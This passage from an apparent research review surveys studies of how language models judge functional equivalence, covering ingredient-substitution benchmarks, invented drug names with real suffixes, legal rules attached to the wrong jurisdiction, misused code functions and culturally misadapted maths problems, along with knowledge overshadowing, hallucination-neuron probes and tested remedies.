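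The instructions changed the models' answers, but the new answers matched the comments less often. If the models had ignored the context, their scores would have stayed about the same.

Senath and colleagues think that the longer prompts distracted the models with irrelevant details. This is plausible, since both models are small and old by current standards. But the scoring could produce the same drop. If a commenter replaced the oil in a muffin recipe with applesauce, a model that suggests melted butter gets no credit, even though the muffins would turn out well. When the prompt contains only the word "oil", a model may name the most popular substitute, which is also the one commenters are most likely to mention. When the prompt contains the whole method, the model may choose something that suits the recipe better but that no commenter tried, so using the context well would lower its score.

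Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask cooks whether each suggestion would work, instead of comparing it with a single comment. They could also keep the ingredient the same and change the dish. Applesauce can replace oil when baking a cake but not when frying chicken, so a model that uses the context should suggest it only for the cake.

### Newer models and stricter tests

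*FlavourBench*, published in August 2026, tested 27 models on choosing three ingredients out of eight. Depending on the task, the models had to find substitutes, ingredients that go well together, or ingredients that fit a diet. Grok 4.6 scored highest with 65.1 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (65.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (64.2), while Claude Fable 5 scored 63.4. Random choices would average about 31. The differences between the top models are too small to identify a winner.

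These scores are weak evidence that a substitution is valid in a particular context. In the substitution tasks, 80% of the raw score comes from how similar the chosen ingredients' vectors are to the original's, and the other 20% from how well the three fit together. The formula doesn't include the dish, so a model that picked the best substitutes for each dish could lose points if they scored low on a fixed measure of similarity. The diet tasks give zero for an ingredient that breaks the rules, but this tests only whether the ingredient is allowed, not whether it performs the needed function.

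*UMAMI* (Thapaliya, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test, in which a model sees a picture of a food and has to find a replacement that meets a nutrient goal. Some questions come in pairs with the same candidates but different pictured foods, so the right answer changes. In others, no candidate qualifies and the model should reject them all. A model therefore can't pass by always picking the same popular substitute. But the test defines a valid replacement by its nutrients, so a food could pass and still ruin the dish.

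### What an answer can reveal about representation

A model can answer correctly by recalling a pair it saw in training. The lookup table often gives the recorded substitute without representing sweetness, fat or anything else about the ingredients. Removing familiar pairs from a test is difficult when a model's training data is secret or too large to search. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) tried to measure memorization by checking 20 recipes written by the model Mixtral. They sorted the ingredients and steps into those they could trace to online sources, those that seemed creative, and nonsense. But the model may have seen sources that they didn't find.

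A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because a model can encode a relation without applying it. GPT-3.5 had the information that a swimming cap keeps water out, but didn't use it to conclude that the cap could hold water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the four-option tool problems fell from 75.3% to 47.3% when pictures replaced the names of the objects. The model still had information about what the objects could do, but it may have failed to recognise them or to connect the pictures with that information.

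Thapaliya and colleagues found a similar failure even when the prompt contained the correct nutrient records. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 55.9% of questions comparing two foods.

Behavioural tests can still rule out some explanations. GPT-4o's 71% accuracy with nine options can't come from choosing the object most associated with the usual tool, because that object was always wrong. But correct answers alone can't distinguish a validity signal from context-shifted similarity.

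A behavioural test would be more informative if combined with an intervention. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for "waterproof" that is active when an open model processes "swimming cap", and switches it off. If the model had inferred its answer from the cap's properties, it should stop choosing the cap to carry water but still recommend it for holding back long hair. If it had only retrieved the fact that people sometimes carry water in a swimming cap, its choice might not change.

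## Errors when an equivalence is carried into the wrong domain

Tests with ingredients and household objects mostly stay within one domain. Studies in medicine, law, software and education have found a different kind of error, in which a model takes a name, rule, function or custom that works in one domain and applies it in another where it fails. Few of these studies were designed to test functional equivalence, and only the drug study examined the models' internal workings, so most links between these errors and the mechanisms described earlier are inferences.

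### Drug names with familiar endings

The ending of a drug's name often shows its class. Drugs ending in "-cillin", such as ampicillin, are antibiotics related to penicillin. The World Health Organization standardises many of these endings, so they are usually reliable, but two drugs with the same ending can differ in what they treat.

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ending alone makes a model treat a name as a drug. They took 653 real drugs from a list of name endings kept by the American Medical Association and made two invented names to match each one:

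| Type of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Real drug | ampicillin |
| Invented beginning, real ending | dimicillin |
| Invented beginning and ending | dimiglimto |

Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Llama-3.1-70B, were asked to choose a definition for each drug name from four options, one of which was "non-existent drug". They were also asked whether each drug was effective for a particular condition.

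In both tests, models mistook invented names with a real drug ending, like "dimicillin", for real drugs more often than fully invented names like "dimiglimto". When choosing a definition, larger models relied on the ending more than models with 7 billion parameters did. On the treatment questions, two models with extra medical training did worst and often accepted even the fully invented names.

Choosing the antibiotic definition for "dimicillin" is partly defensible, because a drug with that name would probably be an antibiotic. The answers about treatment are harder to defend, because they discuss giving a patient a drug that doesn't exist. Most answers that treated such a name as real also expressed no uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash expressed it in 1.8% of these answers, and Meditron3-7B, one of the medical models, in 33.6%.

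Mo and colleagues then measured how much models rely on the ending for real drugs. They compared the probability of the correct definition for the real name (p_real), for the real ending with an invented beginning (p_ending), and for a name with both parts invented (p_neither):

ending score = (p_ending − p_neither) / (p_real − p_neither)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10. The score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three quarters of the name's effect on the model. They calculated a similar score for the beginning. Any remaining effect must come from the combination of the two parts, an interaction like the one in the crossed test of sweeteners and contexts.

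In three 7-billion-parameter models, the drug name's ending contributed most for 120 to 206 of the 653 drugs in the multiple-choice test, and the complete name contributed most for 115 to 157. For many of the other drugs, the models didn't reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. In OLMo-3-7B, the ending mattered slightly more for drugs that appeared less often in the training text (correlation −0.21).

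A model that relies on the ending of a drug's name can attribute facts about one real drug to another. OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that constricts blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. It also credited seliciclib with trial results from other cancer drugs ending in "-ciclib". When the researchers checked 70 answers about invented drugs, they found that 79% contained claims they could trace to real drugs.

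Brand and generic names would allow the opposite test, because they refer to the same active ingredient and swapping them shouldn't change a model's advice. Mo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gallifant and colleagues that calls language models "surprisingly fragile" to drug names in biomedical tests. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on names to identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted which names models use in mental health advice. Answers that mentioned sertraline included the brand name Zoloft 16.5% of the time for clinicians and 35.3% for patients. This count doesn't show whether the advice changes with the name.

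### One set of facts under three legal systems

Suppose a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. Under California law, the teenager may be able to cancel it. Under German law, a legal representative may need to consent to it, before or after the purchase. The three rules address the same problem, but a lawyer can't use one in place of another.

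Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, built 6,149 questions from 55 legal issues that arise in all three places. They designed the wrong options to imitate particular mistakes, such as reversing a rule, swapping the rules of two jurisdictions, or applying one rule too broadly. There were three tasks:

1. Choose the right conclusion for one named jurisdiction.
2. Choose the option that gives the right conclusions for all three.
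3. Match each jurisdiction to its conclusion from a list of candidates.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Combined option | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

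Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know the rules and still attach them to the wrong legal system. Llama's results fit this explanation. In the matching task, it was right 77.8% of the time for California, 66.0% for Germany and 42.4% for China. If those figures cover the same questions, at least half of its answers were partly right, as we would expect if it had confused some of the rules.

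GPT-5.6 shows a different pattern. It was right 47% to 51% of the time for each jurisdiction, only slightly more often than it got all three right. It therefore got all three wrong on at least 42% of the questions. Swapping two rules would leave the third correct, and applying one country's rule everywhere would still be correct for that country, so neither mistake explains these complete failures. Gemini's results show the same pattern.

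Answers in an unexpected format could explain the high failure rate on matching questions. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had independently agreed on the answer, so it would be surprising if newer versions of two of those models failed more than half of the matching questions for lack of legal ability. A breakdown of errors by type of wrong option would help settle this, but the published results don't include one.

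A rule can also be applied outside its scope within a single legal system. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give the example of appeal deadlines in US federal civil cases, which are usually 30 days but 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day rule to someone who lost against the Department of Veterans Affairs is wrong even though its source is real and on the right topic, and a check for invented citations would not catch the error. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers in their small pilot themselves, so it shows how to score such errors but not how often models make them.

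### The right function for a different object

In software, the same mistake can produce code that runs but calculates the wrong thing. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He et al., 2025) describes a program that had to calculate the length of a vector. The model called `np.abs`, a NumPy function that returns absolute values, instead of the vector's `magnitude`. Absolute value and magnitude are the same for a single number, but for the vector (3, −4), `np.abs` returns (3, 4), while the magnitude is 5.

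The researchers hid the names of 3,000 functions in Python code and 3,000 in Java code from GitHub, then asked three coding models to fill them in. They inspected a sample of the answers that didn't match the original. In one category, "intent misuse", the model had chosen a real function that didn't suit the task. The last column of the table multiplies this share by the model's overall rate of mismatches, to give a rough estimate for all its answers:

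| Model | Language | Intent misuse among inspected mismatches | Estimated share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | Python | 30.4% | 7% |
| GitHub Copilot | Python | 25.0% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 23.6% | 3% |
| StarCoder-7B | Java | 27.0% | 15% |
| GitHub Copilot | Java | 22.0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Java | 20.5% | 8% |

These estimates are for older models used for autocompletion, and current coding agents may do much better. The category also includes wrong functions from the correct library, so the rate of confusion between libraries must be lower.

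### An egg hunt at Eid

In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 English maths problems into seven languages and adapt them for local students. One problem involved an Easter egg hunt, which became an egg search competition on Eid in Urdu and Sindhi. Easter and Eid correspond as major religious festivals, but egg hunts aren't an Eid tradition.

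This is a single example, but the researchers counted a related error. The Bengali prompt said the students were in India, where the currency is the rupee, but the models used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of 101 cases. In Hindi, they used rupees every time. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with the national anthem of Bangladesh.

The models often changed names and currencies but left other assumptions in place. They always kept "third-graders", although Pakistani schools call the year "Class 3" and Indian schools call it "Standard 3". All these results come from one prompt and from models available in mid-2025.

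### Four possible causes

At least four causes could produce such errors, and they predict different patterns:

| Cause | Expected errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge overshadowing | The answer for a common condition replaces the answer for a rarer one | Making the rare condition more prominent |
| Property transfer | Similar things acquire each other's properties | Learning which shared properties matter |
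| Relation encoded but not applied | The model states the limit correctly but ignores it in a larger task | Prompting the model to check the limit |
| Missing knowledge of the boundary | The model also fails when asked about the limit directly | Supplying the local rule |

The same error can have more than one cause. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) suggests that superficial resemblance might also cause errors in systems that send each question to a specialised component, because the question could be sent to the wrong one. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no new experiments to test it.

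### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Knowledge overshadowing has the most precise theory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, compare two groups of statements that share most of their words. Applied to sugar, the groups might be:

- "A substitute for sugar in a birthday cake is honey" (common)
- "A substitute for sugar in a low-carbohydrate cake is erythritol" (rare)

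Overshadowing occurs when the model ignores "low-carbohydrate" and answers "honey". The researchers measure it with the relative hallucination rate:

R = p(common answer | rare condition) / p(common answer | common condition)

If the model answers "honey" for 80% of birthday cakes and 40% of low-carbohydrate cakes, R is 0.5.

Three quantities predict R. The first is relative popularity, P, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. The second is relative length, L, the length of the shared words and the rare condition together, divided by the length of the rare condition alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the condition "singer" is one of seven tokens, so L is 7. The third is the size of the model, S. The law has the same form for each when the other two stay fixed:

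R = α log(P/P₀)

R = β log(L/L₀)

R = γ log(S/S₀)

The other symbols are constants. Because the relationship is logarithmic, raising P from 1 to 10 adds as much to R as raising it from 10 to 100. The lines must flatten eventually, since the rate of wrong answers can't exceed 100%.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern by training models from scratch on artificial statements, with P and L as high as 100. They then used the fitted law to predict errors in models they had further trained on invented facts in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50%.

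The effect of length suggests that models can easily miss a short restriction in a long prompt. In one example, GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive. When the researchers lengthened the description of the box but kept the word "dead", the model answered 50%.

The taka error fits this account well. If most Bengali text about money concerns Bangladesh, the language could overshadow the single word "India" in the prompt. Hindi has no such conflict, and the models made no currency errors in it. But the link is inferred, because Suchdev and Lovato didn't measure how often the training text associated Bengali with each country or vary the length of the instruction. The 30-day appeal deadline and `np.abs` could also be common answers that displace rarer ones, but nobody has compared their frequencies.

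The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with the other cases. Larger models relied more on drug endings, as the law would predict, but in *CrossLex* larger models generally did better. The law applies when models of different sizes are trained on the same data, but large commercial models usually have more and better training as well.

### Which cases fit the other causes

The drug names provide the best evidence for property transfer. Mo and colleagues used activation patching to insert hidden states from names like "dimicillin" into prompts with names like "dimiglimto". This raised the probability of the definition that matched the ending. The effect was strongest at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and in later layers at the end of the prompt. States from names with a real beginning and an invented ending had much less effect.

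They also used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the hidden state that controlled the choice. Shifting the layer 8 hidden state along this direction made the model reject 84% of the invented drugs it had strongly favoured calling real. Shifting it the other way made the model accept 76% of those it had strongly favoured calling non-existent. Shifting it along a random direction had almost no effect.

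The ending therefore helps cause the error, but these experiments don't show how. Training may have made the drugs' vectors similar, causing the drugs to acquire each other's properties, as in the theory of property transfer. Or the model may have learned a separate rule that links each ending to a class. Comparing the vectors of antazoline and naphazoline during training, before and after the model starts to confuse them, would help distinguish these explanations.

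The egg hunt may also be property transfer, but a simpler explanation is that the model replaced the festival's name and left the rest of the sentence alone, without representing egg hunts as part of Eid. Asking the same model whether people hunt for eggs at Eid would help distinguish the two explanations. If it answers correctly, it had the relevant knowledge and didn't apply it.

*CrossLex* makes a similar comparison. Models answered almost every question about a single jurisdiction correctly but failed to match the same rules to three jurisdictions. This would happen if they encoded the relation between a rule and its jurisdiction but didn't apply it, although the possible formatting problem weakens the evidence for GPT-5.6 and Gemini. Copying a hidden state to a later position corrected some errors in analogies about authors and composers, but nobody appears to have tried this with legal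 rules.

Missing knowledge explains some failures of smaller models. When the question named the jurisdiction, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 94.8% of the time for China but only 57.1% for Germany. It probably hadn't learned some of the German rules, so it couldn't have confused or misapplied them. Missing knowledge could also contribute to the drug errors, since 37 of the 653 real names never appeared in OLMo's training text. And a model couldn't learn from any text that "dimicillin" doesn't exist, so it would have to infer this from the name's absence from its training text.

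### Whether internal warning signs carry over

If errors in different domains had a common internal sign, a detector trained in one domain could detect errors in another. Earlier research found that the activity of fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, called "hallucination neurons", predicts wrong answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the same neurons predict errors across six domains, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

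For each neuron, they multiplied its activity by the length of the vector through which it affects the hidden state. They then trained a classifier on these values to separate right answers from wrong ones, using a penalty that made it rely on only a few neurons. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
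| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Law and science transferred best to each other, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to similar kinds of reasoning.

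Some classifiers scored far below chance when transferred to another domain, so they tended to rate right answers as more likely to be wrong than wrong answers. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions. In Phi-3.5-mini, classifiers trained on law and science scored 0.256 and 0.332 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons linked to errors in one domain can be linked to correct answers in another.

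There are other possible explanations. All three transfers were to moral questions, and some test sets were small, with as few as 26 questions for one model. The Nemotron classifier scored only 0.563 on code itself, so it had learned little about errors even there. The domains also used different tasks, including classifying the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerable code. A classifier might have detected which answer the model was about to give, like the truth probes that ranked statements backwards when the expected answer changed. Testing the same task format in every domain would help rule this out.

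The selected neurons also varied within a domain. When the researchers retrained a classifier from different random starting points, the overlap between the sets of neurons averaged 0.47 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Switching the selected neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The experiment counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so it didn't isolate errors about equivalence. It still gives a reason to doubt that a detector trained on mix-ups between drug names would catch a legal rule applied in the wrong domain.

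### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to state the domain in the prompt, but the results are mixed. In *CrossLex*, the strongest models were almost always right when the question named one jurisdiction. But in three quarters of the Bengali cases, the taka appeared even though the prompt named India. Neither study tested the same prompts without the place name, so they don't show how much the name helped.

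Yang and colleagues gave models passages retrieved from the law of the right jurisdiction. The models then chose the correct answer more often in some settings, but made only limited gains on a score that also required the correct legal source. This suggests that either missing knowledge was not the main problem or the search did not always find the right passages.

Further training on *CrossLex* questions substantially improved smaller models' citations and kept their answers accurate. The training and test questions described different facts, but none of the 55 legal issues was reserved for the test, so the models may have learned the rules for those issues instead of a general habit of checking which law applies.

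Step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to accept invented drugs, but slightly more likely to reject real ones. In software, Zhuo and colleagues tested Dr.Fix, a staged procedure in which a model looks for a misused function, classifies the mistake, explains it and proposes a correction. For Python function names, GPT-4o produced 31 exact repairs when asked only to correct any misuse, 66 with the staged procedure, and 71 when the prompts also included definitions and examples of the error types. Most of the gain came from the stages. The test mixed unsuitable functions with other errors, such as functions that don't exist, so the effect on unsuitable functions alone is unclear.

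Zhang and colleagues designed a remedy specifically for overshadowing. Their method, CoDA, hides parts of the prompt to find a condition that the model is neglecting, then favours answers that become more likely when the condition is present. An invented example shows the calculation:

| Answer | Probability with "low-carbohydrate" | Probability without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| honey | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
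| erythritol | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

The model would normally answer "honey", but "erythritol" has a higher ratio. The method excludes words with less than 1% of the top word's probability so that very unlikely words aren't chosen.

The researchers compared CoDA with other methods on three kinds of question. One asked for a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, another came with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned, and a third tested overshadowed facts about time. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat:

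| Method | Changed proverb | Contradictory passage | Facts about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 28.8% | 8.5% | 41.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.1% | 19.2% | 40.4% |
| Most consistent of several answers | 27.6% | 9.4% | 40.2% |
| CoDA | 41.9% | 26.8% | 65.0% |

Choosing the most consistent answer barely helped, perhaps because the model kept repeating the same common error. CoDA did better but still left many answers wrong. Nobody appears to have tested CoDA on the drug, legal or currency errors. The currency case would be a good test because the neglected condition is a single word.

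Changing the hidden state directly is another option, since one direction in it controlled whether OLMo accepted an invented drug. But Mo and colleagues tested the change only on invented names. The model also recognises many real drugs mainly by their endings, so suppressing that signal could make it reject real drugs too.
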